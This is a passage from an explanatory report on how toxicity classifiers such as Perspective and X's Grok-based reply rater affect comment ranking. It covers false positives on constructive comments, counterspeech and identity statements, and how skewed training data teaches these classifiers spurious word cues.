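With a threshold of 0.5, a ranking system that used only the toxicity score would penalise about 2% of these comments. If it used the highest of all nine scores, it would penalise at least 30.5%, because that many pass the threshold on "inflammatory" alone, and as many as 79% if the attributes were independent.

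Not all of these would be false positives, since a newspaper can publish a trivial or provocative comment. When two annotators checked 100 of the earlier comments, the classifier's decisions on "inflammatory" matched theirs only 71% of the time. Times moderators had accepted every one of these comments, so at a threshold of 0.5, the "likely to reject" attribute would have been wrong about more than a quarter of them.

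### Adding predicted engagement

Social networks usually start from predictions of what each user will do with a post, such as like it, reply to it or share it. A toxicity penalty can be added to such a system:

rank score = (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …) − v × t

Each p is the predicted probability of one action. Suppose predicted engagement adds up to 0.7 for a provocative comment and 0.2 for a quiet, careful one. Both have toxicity scores of 0.9. With a weight of 0.5 on toxicity, the provocative comment gets 0.25 and the quiet one gets −0.25. A bland comment with engagement of 0.2 and toxicity of 0.05 gets 0.175 and ranks between them. The provocative comment's engagement offsets its toxicity penalty, but the quiet comment has too little engagement to do the same, even if its toxicity score is a mistake.

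Readers seem to reward provocative comments. Earlier research summarised by Rajadesingan found that Times comments with profanity and partisan language got more recommendations from readers but were less likely to become NYT Picks. The consequences can be much more serious on a social network. Amnesty International's *X's Recommender System Technical Explainer* (2025) concludes that X's design choices amplified false and harmful content about Muslims and migrants during the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom.

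X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its ranking code several times. X describes a model based on Grok, its own language model, that predicts the probability of each kind of engagement and combines the predictions in a weighted sum. This sum matches the first part of the formula above. It is harder to establish whether X subtracts anything for abuse.

Twitter's 2023 release included the training code for two text classifiers. The pAbuse classifier detected violations of the rules, such as hate speech and targeted harassment, while pToxicity detected "marginal content" such as insults, which the rules allowed. Documentation on GitHub lists "coarse-grained downranking" among the functions of Twitter's visibility filter, and downranking would be a natural response to insults that broke no rule. But Twitter had removed part of the filter's code and withheld several other models, so outsiders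 could not trace how a pToxicity score changed a tweet's position.

Even the complete code might not have settled the question. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the release, training data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different data sets. The code did include some adjustments unrelated to a post's content. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, pointed out that a paid subscription could double a user's score among people who did not follow them and quadruple it among those who did. A multiplier of that size could easily outweigh a moderate penalty for rudeness.

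X released more code in August 2026, including its filter for problematic content, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, the blogger onyxdigital read the part that handles replies and found that a Grok model rates a reply from 0 to 3 when either the author of the original post or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers. A reply rated 0 receives a label that can limit its reach, and the system separately saves a ranking score of zero for it.

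X did not publish the instructions given to the model, saying that this would make the system easier to game. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether a rude but well-argued reply would get a 0 or a 3. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also doubts that publishing part of the code brings clarity, because Grok's role in ranking posts is unclear. The code is good evidence that X uses a language model to rate replies and can limit their reach, but it does not show how much weight abuse carries in the rating.

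### Down-ranking compared with removal

The main argument for down-ranking comments instead of removing them is that the classifier's mistakes do less damage. When Twitter changed how it ordered replies in 2018, DIGIT reported that suspect tweets would stay on the site but move into a section behind a "show more replies" button. The new system relied partly on behaviour, such as whether a tweet had led people to block its author. According to Fortune (2018), Twitter wanted to act on potentially abusive tweets before anyone had to report them. Acting that early means relying on weaker evidence, which is easier to justify when the tweet remains available.

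A site can choose not to remove comments, but it has to show them in some order, and any order puts some comments far down the page. If a site shows the newest comments first, a thoughtful comment from this morning may be in fortieth place by the evening, even without a classifier. The fair comparison for a toxicity ranking is therefore the order the site would otherwise have used, which may bury even more good comments.

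The further people read, the milder down-ranking is compared with removal. On an article with eight comments, most readers may see the last one. Suppose that on an article with 800 comments, 80% of readers reach the third comment and 5% reach the fortieth. A comment that falls from third place to fortieth then loses about 94% of its audience, which is close to removal. On a site that counts recommendations, a low position can also be self-reinforcing, because few people see the comment and can recommend it.

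Because each error seems minor, sites can also down-rank many more comments than they would remove. Suppose a site removes only the most extreme comments and wrongly removes 20 good ones, each of which 500 people would have read. Those errors prevent 10,000 readings. Now suppose the site instead down-ranks every comment its classifier flags, including the 475 false positives from the example at the start, and each of those loses 100 readers. That prevents 47,500 readings, nearly five times as many, although no writer loses more than a fifth of their audience.

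Those writers are also unlikely to complain, because they can't easily tell that a comment has dropped in rank. Low readership could just as well mean that the comment was dull. A rejection is easier to detect. A commenter at the Times can ask for an email when a comment is published, and can guess what happened if no email comes. The paper bars "excessive comments" on its moderation, including ones that ask it to approve a comment, but the commenter at least knows to try again with different wording.

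X has started to address this. Bell (2026) reports in *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their…* that in August X began testing a tool that shows users the labels attached to their account and posts, so they can check whether X has "shadowbanned" a post, or quietly limited its reach. However, Onyxdigital found a gap. The system does not apply the label for replies rated 0 to government accounts or accounts with a high reputation score, but it still saves a ranking score of zero for them. If the tool displays only labels, as X's description suggests, the owners of those accounts would see no sign of this score. Onyxdigital had not been able to try the tool.

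Users in the European Union have a stronger claim to an explanation. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post's visibility, and onyxdigital notes that the law counts demotion in ranking as a restriction. It is less clear how this applies to a site that sorts every comment by score. A platform that labels particular posts can notify their authors, but in a sorted list every comment except the first ranks below another, and the site may never have decided to restrict any of them.

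## Constructive comments that receive high toxicity scores

A ranking rule that penalises toxicity can push a good comment down the ranking because it is rude, or because a classifier wrongly scores it as rude. Kolhatkar and colleagues built the Constructive Comments Corpus (C3), the collection of 12,000 news comments mentioned at the start, to find out how often comments are both constructive and toxic.

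### How raters labelled C3

The comments in C3 respond to opinion articles that The Globe and Mail published between 2012 and 2016, and none are replies to other comments. The researchers paid raters in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia 8 cents per judgment. They hired them through Figure Eight, which Jigsaw had also used to find raters when the site had a different name.

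Three to five people rated each comment. They read the article and the comment, said whether they agreed with the comment's view, ticked the characteristics from two lists that applied, and decided whether the comment was constructive overall. Test questions screened out raters who scored below 70%. A comment counted as constructive if more than half of its raters said so, which produced 6,516 constructive comments and 5,484 others.

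The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each characteristic affected the overall verdict. In the table, a positive number means that the characteristic made raters more likely to judge a comment "constructive", and a negative number means that it made them less likely to. Numbers further from zero indicate stronger effects.

| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Encourages dialogue | 0.77 |
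| Provides a solution | 0.74 |
| Targets specific points | 0.59 |
| Provides evidence | 0.58 |
| Tells a personal story | 0.53 |
| Is provocative | −0.38 |
| Does not respect others' views | −0.39 |
| Is sarcastic | −0.42 |
| Is not relevant to the article | −0.84 |
| Is unsubstantial | −1.17 |

The rating form listed disrespect as a non-constructive characteristic, so raters had a clear hint to mark rude comments down, but they did so only mildly. Disrespect carried a third as much weight as a lack of substance, and offering a solution more than offset the disrespect.

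The agreement figure of 0.71 given earlier for these labels is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Raters were unanimous on two thirds of the comments and seriously divided on about a tenth.

Raters may call a comment constructive because they agree with its opinion. Ratings of agreement and constructiveness had a correlation of 0.56. To see how much this mattered, the researchers took comments that at least one rater agreed with and at least one disagreed with, and compared the constructiveness ratings of one rater from each side. The two raters gave the same verdict 81.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.57. So people can recognise a constructive comment they disagree with, but the lower alpha suggests that their opinions still have some influence.

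The labels also slightly overcount constructive comments. A professional moderator who checked 100 comments agreed with the crowd on 87, and most of the disagreements were over comments that only the crowd found constructive. One of these was "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted", which the moderator faulted for leaving no room for other views.

### How often constructive comments are toxic

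Kolhatkar and colleagues found almost no linear correlation (−0.02) between constructiveness ratings and Perspective's toxicity scores in C3.

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise constructive comments from Perspective's toxicity-related scores alone, including insult, threat, sexually explicit and "likely to reject", and it reached an F1 of 0.67. If 0.67 is the F1 for the constructive class, labelling every comment constructive would do slightly better, at 0.70, because 54% of the comments are constructive. Using Perspective's scores for incoherent, unsubstantial and spam comments instead raised the F1 to 0.88, although comment length may explain some of that improvement.

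Perspective's own errors could be hiding a real relationship, so it helps to look at toxicity ratings made by people. In an earlier set of Globe and Mail comments, Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017), in *Constructive Language in News Comments*, found that 17.89% of the constructive comments were toxic, compared with 21.42% of the non-constructive ones. Kolhatkar, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus*, break these ratings down by severity. Converted from percentages to comments, they look like this:

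| Raters' judgment | Constructive | Non-constructive |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 495 | 407 |
| Mildly toxic | 97 | 80 |
| Toxic | 8 | 27 |
| Very toxic | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 603 | 518 |

Most of the toxicity was mild, a category for comments that express anger or frustration or that only some people would find toxic. Counting only the more serious categories, 1.8% of the constructive comments were toxic, compared with 6.0% of the others. The researchers report no significant difference in toxicity between the two groups. That fits the mild category well, but chance would not usually produce a threefold gap in the more serious ones. However, the gap is based on only 42 comments, and the raters agreed poorly about how toxic a comment was (alpha = 0.18).

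If a site used a classifier that reproduced these ratings perfectly and hid every comment rated even mildly toxic, the share of constructive comments on the page would rise from 53.8% to 54.9%. The site would also hide 108 constructive comments.

The newspaper had already moderated all of these comments, apparently with a filter for abusive words and reports from readers, so the worst abuse is missing. Toxicity would probably be a better guide to quality in an unmoderated stream, because plain abuse seldom comes with reasons or evidence. But many news sites rank comments only after moderation, and the C3 comments are a fair model for those sites. The word filter may also have removed constructive comments that contained strong swear words. If so, both collections understate how often such comments occur.

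### Polite posts that draw toxic replies

Site operators might accept losing some constructive comments if ranking by toxicity kept discussions civil. Such ranking would work best if toxic posts were the ones that drew toxic replies. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, tested the connection between the toxicity of posts and replies on 1.44 million Reddit posts from 2021 to 2023, using OpenAI's moderation model to score each post and up to ten of its direct replies.

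About 8% of the posts were toxic, but 53% had at least one toxic reply. Only 6% of all posts were toxic and received a toxic reply, so most of the posts that received toxic replies were not toxic themselves. The 53% is within the range expected by chance. About 12% of the replies were toxic, and if they had been scattered at random, between 47% and 72% of posts would have received at least one, depending on how many replies each post had.

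The average toxicity of the replies is a better measure. Its rank correlation with the toxicity of the original post was only 0.26. It correlated more strongly with how controversial the post was, at 0.48, and with the predictions of a model the researchers trained on the posts' text, at 0.70. A site that wants to avoid hostile threads could therefore do much better by predicting the toxicity of the replies than by scoring the toxicity of the post.

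Seckin and colleagues use the term "constructive conflict" for posts that are controversial but draw few toxic replies. Examples include posts about student loan forgiveness, health insurance and climate change. Among controversial posts, those with more questions tended to get milder replies. The researchers warn that a feed favouring only low-toxicity posts may fill up with neutral ones and lose the controversial posts that attract different points of view.

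A post can draw mild replies without being constructive. One of the posts least likely to attract toxicity asks whether everyone could move somewhere colder if global warming becomes a problem. The question is polite, but it would probably count as unsubstantial by C3's criteria.

### Friendly swearing and mock insults

Evidence about false positives varies widely in quality. Many of the best-known examples are sentences that a journalist made up and typed into Perspective. They prove that the classifier could make a certain mistake, but not that it did so often. Researchers who score real posts and compare the results with human judgments can estimate an error rate, at least for their sample. To prove that a comment lost readers because of a false positive, they would need the site's own records of scores and positions.

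The most quoted made-up example comes from Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017). Perspective gave "This is awesome" a toxicity score of 0.03 and "This is fucking awesome" a score of 0.98. The claim that women are not as smart as men scored 0.04. On a page sorted from least to most toxic, that claim would appear close to "This is awesome" and far above "This is fucking awesome". Jigsaw responded that Perspective was a "work in progress" and that false positives were to be expected while the system improved.

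Insults can also be friendly. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) examined how Perspective scored tweets by drag performers. They drew on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ friends trade insults to show affection and to prepare each other to cope with worse hostility from outsiders.

The paper includes ten harmless texts that Perspective wrongly flagged and ten politely worded but hateful texts that it missed. A later project, *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, tested newer systems on these texts and found that they did somewhat better but still had difficulty. The twenty texts were chosen because Perspective failed on them, so they make a hard test but cannot show how often a newer system fails on ordinary posts.

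USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports research by Dorn in which tweets from less-represented gender groups received higher toxicity scores, and tweets by non-binary users were more likely to be misclassified as toxic. The researchers think the classifiers probably wrongly label language common in queer communities as harmful. That explanation is plausible, but a difference in average scores cannot confirm it, since the groups may also write about different subjects, or face more hostility and respond with hostile tweets of their own.

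Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of a targeted group use for themselves. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies, including the one on drag performers, in which classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs too often. Whether such a word is an insult depends on who says it to whom, so more training data would not solve the problem for a classifier that is given only the text. The classifier would need information about the writer and the person addressed, which many sites do not have and some users would not want to give.

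### Counterspeech and quoted abuse

People who write counterspeech, which is a reply that argues against a hateful or false claim, often have to repeat the claim. In one reply from a research dataset, the writer points out that the charge that Jews are born greedy comes from medieval stereotypes and has nothing to do with how Jews handle money. The reply contains the whole slur it rejects, but philosophers would say that the writer mentions the slur without using it.

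Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often classifiers confuse mentioning hateful language with using it. They took hateful statements paired with replies written by human experts, and checked that the replies repeated wording from the statements. A good classifier should flag every statement and none of the replies.

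| Perspective attribute | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| Identity attack | 21% | 33% |
| Insult | 4% | 61% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 90 replies, so they are imprecise. For the toxicity attribute, the margin of error is about 7.5 points either way. Even at the lower end of that range, Perspective would flag roughly one reply in eight. GPT-4 did better, flagging 9% of the replies.

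These errors are particularly damaging in a ranked thread. Suppose ten people post hateful statements and ten others each rebut one of them. At the rates in the table, the toxicity attribute would flag about six of the hateful statements and two of the rebuttals. If the site moved all flagged comments down, four hateful statements would stay near the top and two rebuttals would drop. Switching to the insult attribute would leave nearly all the rebuttals unflagged but also miss six of the hateful statements.

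Putting the abuse in quotation marks does not seem to keep a reply from being flagged. The researchers tested this only with language models. Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 flagged 29% of those with quotation marks and 7% of those without. The 29% appears to come from just seven replies, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but a larger set of replies to misinformation showed a similar gap. The researchers had expected a gap because people who quote directly tend to repeat more severe language.

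All the replies to hate speech came from experts, who probably write more carefully than most people arguing online. Ordinary counterspeech is likely to be angrier, and some of it would deserve a high score. Other kinds of comment also risk undeserved high scores, such as a moderator's note explaining which abusive remark they deleted, or testimony from someone who repeats what an attacker shouted. A site could not safely exempt every quotation because, as Gligorić and colleagues point out, people can also use mentioned language to hide what they really mean.

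### News talk and political criticism

Perspective also gave high scores to calm discussion of unpleasant subjects. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested it on 51 transcripts from February 2019, split equally among PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's The Rachel Maddow Show and Fox News's Hannity. A research assistant read the transcripts and marked any turn (one speaker's uninterrupted remarks) that seemed particularly uncivil. The researchers compared these marks with the turns that scored at least 0.5 for toxicity.

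| Programme | Uncivil turns per show, human judgment | Turns per show scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hannity | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| The Rachel Maddow Show | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| PBS NewsHour | 0.29 | 1.41 |

Over the 17 PBS shows, this comes to 24 flagged turns and only 5 that the assistant marked as uncivil. The assistant had therefore not marked at least 19 of the flagged turns. Some of those may have been slightly rude, because the assistant was looking for clear cases.

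Perspective did much better on longer passages. Pairs of raters also judged 219 excerpts of about 200 words each. Of the excerpts they found civil or borderline, only one scored above 0.5. A single harsh word may affect the score less when more text surrounds it. If so, this kind of false positive is more likely in short comments than in long ones.

To find the words responsible, the researchers placed 2,671 words from the programmes into five neutral sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page". Dozens of inoffensive words each raised the toxicity score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher. Some were words for identities. Many others concerned violence or sex, including "killed", "shooting", "rape" and "sexual", which are hard to avoid when discussing a murder trial or an abuse scandal. The list also included "hypocrisy", "garbage" and "Dick", which in these programmes was always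 someone's name.

Another 325 words had a smaller effect. They include much of the vocabulary of political criticism, such as "fraud", "lies", "criminal" and "racism", as well as the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Test sentences scored above 0.11 on average with these words, compared with 0.09 with ordinary words. An increase of 0.02 or 0.03 could move a comment past many others on a page sorted by score, though it would make no difference on a site that only hides comments scoring above 0.8. A comment that accuses a minister of lying about fraud may contain several of these words.

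Perspective made the opposite error with sarcasm, giving low toxicity scores to language that people found uncivil. One passage from MSNBC mocks the president as "his majesty" and remarks that he does not read. Raters gave it 7.75 on a scale where 10 is the most uncivil, but its toxicity score was 0.15. Partly for this reason, Perspective rated PBS as slightly less civil than MSNBC, while people found PBS clearly more civil. If comments were ranked by these scores, contemptuous comments would rank higher when they were ironic.

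PBS also broadcast blunt but well-founded remarks. A teacher whose school had suffered a shooting a year earlier called arming teachers the stupidest idea they had ever heard, and explained that a gun in the classroom would not have helped that day. Hede and colleagues include the remark among PBS passages with offensive words. They consider most of these passages civil overall, but do not give the toxicity score for this one.

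Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais and others that compared Perspective's ratings of tweets by members of Congress with human judgments of incivility. Perspective's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. A classifier would get that score if, for example, a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it found a third of all the uncivil tweets. F1 alone is not enough to determine how many of the errors were false positives. Some of the errors also occurred because political incivility includes things that Perspective was not designed to detect.

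### Sexual health, personal stories and compliments

These studies provide little evidence about the sexually explicit and flirtation attributes. Hede and colleagues tested only the toxicity score. In the C3 experiments, the sexually explicit score was one of a group of features, and the researchers did not report its effect separately. The audit of published New York Times comments described earlier covered nine other attributes. The remaining evidence consists of individual texts, such as the previously mentioned text from RealToxicityPrompts in which a woman reports an assault.

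Words such as "sex", "raped" and "intercourse" produced false positives for toxicity in the neutral sentences, while words such as "HIV" and "tumor" had a smaller effect. One of the PBS passages, a woman's account of being sexually abused and then "lent out" to powerful men, contains both "sexual" and "intercourse". If such words raise a general toxicity score, they may well have a stronger effect on an attribute designed to find sexual content.

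It is hard to decide whether high scores for sexually explicit content or flirtation would be errors. A comment that explains how an infection spreads during sex, or how to check a breast for lumps, arguably fits the definition of sexually explicit. A reader who tells a cancer patient that she looks wonderful in her new wig has complimented her appearance, so a high flirtation score would be correct. A better classifier would not help in these cases, so a site that wants to keep such comments should leave both attributes out of its ranking.

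A high flirtation score for "What a beautiful piece of writing" would be a false positive, because the comment praises someone's writing and is neither a pickup line nor a remark about anyone's looks. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need a sample of friendly comments that people had labelled for flirtation.

### Rude comments that readers find useful

The remark about arming teachers is informed but arguably also rude, so it may deserve a high toxicity score, as may the comment about Trump and Clinton. A news report that quotes a killer's threat does not deserve a high score.

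A site can tell the two cases apart by showing the comment to several people who don't know its score and asking separately whether it is toxic and whether it is constructive. If they say it is constructive and not toxic, the classifier made a mistake. If they say it is both, the problem is the ranking rule. In much the same process, all three raters and a professional moderator judged the comment about Trump and Clinton toxic, and two of the raters and the moderator also judged it constructive.

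Whether a constructive comment can also be toxic depends partly on what people understand by "constructive". The definition that Kolhatkar and colleagues used for the earlier comments begins with an intention to create a civil dialogue. Under a strict reading, a rude comment cannot be constructive, so the two categories do not overlap. The moderator who checked those comments rejected some that the crowd had accepted, partly because they were insulting and disrespectful. The crowd read the definition less strictly and rated 108 comments, nearly a fifth of all the constructive ones, as both constructive and at least mildly toxic.

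On a moderated news site, comments that are both rude and useful may therefore be the larger problem. In the audit of published Times comments, only 1.9% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, so false positives at that threshold can make up at most 1.9% of those comments. The two figures come from different newspapers, though, and the Times moderates more strictly than most.

### High thresholds

Sites set high thresholds, such as Coral's 0.8 or Discourse's 0.9, to limit false positives. Defenders of these systems can argue that this eliminates many of the errors in practice, and some of the scores reported between 2017 and 2021 show that they are partly right. The first four texts in the table are harmless, and the last two are attacks from Hannity that raters found very uncivil.

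| Text | Toxicity score | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.8 | Flagged at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is fucking awesome" | 0.98 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A woman quotes her parents, who called her "very stupid" | 0.93 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I am a gay black woman" | 0.87 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" | 0.32 | No | No | No |
| Host calls opponents "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | No |
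| Host describes the Democratic Party as "psychotic" and "unhinged" | 0.78 | Yes | No | No |

Engadget reported the third of these scores, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported the fourth. The scores come from different versions of Perspective, so the table illustrates the problem but is not a test of any one version.

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier no longer flags the sentence in which a woman states her identity, but it also misses both attacks. It still flags the friendly swearing and the quoted insult. Raising the threshold therefore helps most when a false cue adds a moderate amount to the score. It does little for a comment with a strong swear word, because such a comment can score as high as real abuse.

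High thresholds also don't help on a site that sorts comments by score. The Black woman's agreement with another reader scored 0.32, which is below every site's deletion threshold, but the same sentence scored 0.03 when it came from "a French man". If hundreds of comments on a page scored between the two, the woman's comment would appear hundreds of places lower than the man's.

Researchers often use lower thresholds than sites do. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers usually chose a threshold for each study and often didn't report it. A study that counts every text scoring above 0.5 as toxic will include many errors that a newspaper's threshold would avoid, so its results can't show how often newspapers make those errors.

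### Evidence from live sites

The tests above show how a classifier scored a text, and none of them tracked a comment's position on a live site. The closest is the audit of published Times comments, but Perspective scored those comments long after readers had seen them, so the scores did not affect where they appeared.

A Motherboard article mentions that Facebook suspended a Black mother after she posted copies of racist threats she had received, and that Twitter suspended Jewish activists for answering antisemitic messages with phrases such as "fuck off". Facebook seems to have mistaken quoted abuse for abuse, whereas the activists were rude. But the article does not establish whether a classifier or a human moderator made either decision, and neither case involves comment ranking.

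According to Gligorić and colleagues, Facebook's guidelines for publishers explained how to write counterspeech so that it would not be mistaken for hate speech. Facebook would have had little reason to publish this advice if the mistake never happened on its platform. However, the advice is not evidence of how often it happened or how many readers missed a comment because of it.

A site could find out with little effort how many of the comments its toxicity score pushes down are constructive. It would record each comment's score and position, take a random sample of the comments that the score had pushed down, and ask people to judge them without seeing the score. To estimate how many readers those comments lost, it could show some visitors the same comments ranked without the score.

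## How training data teach a classifier the wrong cues

Many of the false positives described above result from a single word, such as "gay", "sexual" or the name Dick. Jigsaw's Perspective classifier learned to react to these words from training comments in which they often appeared alongside abuse. Such a word is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label correct.

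### Why a model uses any feature that predicts the label

Training adjusts a model to lower its total penalty on the training comments. The model will come to use any feature that helps lower that penalty, whether or not the feature has anything to do with rudeness.

Suppose 10% of the comments in a training set are toxic. One word, perhaps the name of a religious group, appears in 100 comments, 60 toxic and 40 harmless. A model that uses only the base rate scores each of these comments 0.1. The table compares that score with two others, using the cross-entropy penalty described earlier.

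| Score for comments with the word | Penalty on 60 toxic comments | Penalty on 40 harmless comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 138.2 | 4.2 | 142.4 |
| 0.6 | 30.6 | 36.7 | 67.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 92.1 | 98.4 |

A score of 0.6 cuts the penalty by more than half, and no other single score gives a lower total. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.6.

Simple classifiers make this adjustment in log-odds:

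log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Logistic regression adds a weight for each word in a comment to a starting value, then converts the total, which is in log-odds, into a probability. In this example the starting value is −2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1. The word gets a weight of about 2.6, which multiplies the odds of toxicity by 13.5 and raises the total to +0.41, or a probability of 0.6. A comment that only states the writer's membership in the group therefore scores 0.6 if none of its other words carries any weight.

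Real classifiers also learn to recognise insults, which helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose the training set has 10,000 comments and the model recognises an insult in three quarters of the toxic ones, whether or not they contain the word. Among the comments that contain the word but no recognised insult, 15 are toxic and 40 are harmless, so the best score for them is 0.27. The best score for comments with neither is about 0.03. If the model recognised insults in 98% of the toxic comments, a comment with the word but no recognised insult would score only 0.03. No site would flag a comment for that score, but it is still more than ten times the score of other harmless comments, so the comment would rank lower on a page sorted by score.

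Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, show the same effect in a classifier trained on film reviews. It gave a strong positive weight to "spielberg" because critics tend to like Steven Spielberg's films. The name of the action star Steven Seagal counted more heavily against a film than the word "failure". Wang and Culotta call a word's link to the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. By this definition, names of ethnic groups have no genuine link to toxicity; they correlate with toxic comments because people harass those groups.

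Ordinary tests rarely expose such a cue, because the test comments usually come from the same source as the training comments and contain the same link. In the example above, a model that ignores the word classifies all 100 comments as harmless and gets 40 right. A model that relies on the word classifies them all as toxic and gets 60 right, but it produces 40 false positives, while the first model produces none. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) describes this problem in classifiers that were likely to mark "You are a good woman" as sexist because of the word "woman".

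Even a perfect AUC can hide a spurious cue, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a little algebra. Let T be 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one, and let N be 1 if the comment contains an identity word and 0 if it doesn't. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

If α is 0.4, the second score is 0 for harmless comments without an identity word and 0.4 for harmless comments with one. Toxic comments score 1 or 1.4. Every toxic comment still scores above every harmless one, so both scores have an AUC of 1. But a site that sorts by the second score puts every harmless comment with an identity word below all the other harmless comments.

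### "I am a gay man"

The best-known case comes from Jigsaw. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a toxicity model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The researchers listed 51 common identity terms and counted how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.

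The first two columns of figures in the table come from the paper. The third is a rough estimate of the share of comments with each term that were toxic, using the 9.6% toxicity rate in the paper's test set. For "gay", the calculation is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Estimated share toxic among comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
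| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

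The figures for "gay" are very close to those for the invented word in the worked example. The figures for the rarest terms are unreliable because only about 26 comments contained "transgender" and about 38 contained "bisexual".

Dixon and colleagues concluded that the model had over-generalised. As a convolutional network, it could in principle have learned to tell a self-description from an insult. But they argue that with too little data, the model has "no error signal" that would require it to make the distinction. By the estimate above, only about 270 of the training comments, or 0.2%, were harmless and contained "gay", so a model could score all of them too high and barely increase its overall error. Self-descriptions were probably rarer still, because the comments came from pages meant for discussing encyclopedia articles.

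Google gives a similar account of Perspective in its teaching material. The team had checked the raters' labels before release, and the model did well on the test data, but users then found the false positives. A second audit showed that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were correctly labelled toxic. The training set had too few harmless comments containing those terms. This pattern holds for "gay" in the Wikipedia data, but not for "black", "white" or "muslim", which appeared mostly in harmless comments. Google may have been describing a larger, later training set.

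When a word wrongly raises a comment's toxicity score, the people who use it can sometimes benefit. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first, harmless comments containing "gay" may be published sooner than others.

### Searching for abuse

In the Wikipedia case, the labels were sound but the sample was lopsided. Many other training sets are lopsided because their creators searched for abusive posts. Only about 0.7% of random tweets are hateful, according to the *HateDay* figures given earlier, so 10,000 random tweets would include about 70 hateful ones. Researchers therefore often search for words they expect to find in abusive posts.

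Davidson and others built a widely used set of 24,783 tweets by searching for 1,000 terms from HateBase, an online database of hate speech. Raters called 77% of the tweets offensive and 6% hate speech, leaving only 17% as examples of ordinary speech. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a simple classifier on the set and inspected its word weights. The classifier treated "Charlie", "bird" and "yankees" as evidence against hate speech. All three are in HateBase but usually have harmless meanings, so the search had returned many harmless tweets containing them.

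*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares keyword search with a milder method, drawing a random sample and then adding posts that are more likely to be abusive. The Davidson set had the highest concentration of slurs and profanity of the three sets examined. Keyword search also lowered the share of offensive posts that were abusive. Such a set therefore trains a classifier on a lot of swearing that attacks nobody but is labeled "offensive".

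Published results can look too good for the same reason. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) found that scores on popular datasets fell sharply under more realistic conditions. The bias was most noticeable in datasets built by focused searches, and it had a greater effect on datasets with more implicit abuse, such as stereotypes expressed without slurs. This is probably because implicit abuse has few telltale words, so a classifier relies on the topic instead.

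### Toxic and harmless examples from different places

A classifier can also learn where a comment came from. Suppose a developer takes toxic examples from a gaming forum and harmless ones from a newspaper. Words such as "lag" and "respawn" then predict toxicity, while "editorial" predicts harmlessness. The classifier may do well on test comments from the same two sites but still rate a polite question about a game as toxic.

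False cues can be subtler when all the training comments come from one site. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) found that the harmless examples in Wikipedia's toxicity data lean towards topics specific to Wikipedia. A classifier trained on this data could therefore treat talk of edits and citations as a sign of civility, which would seldom help civil comments on a newspaper's site because few of them mention those topics.

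Sap and colleagues note an extreme case in which one user wrote 99% of the racist tweets in a popular dataset and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones. A model trained on that dataset could do well on it by recognising how three people write. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) reports more generally that datasets with implicit abuse and biased sampling contain features that usually don't carry over to other datasets.

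### Dialect and the people who label comments

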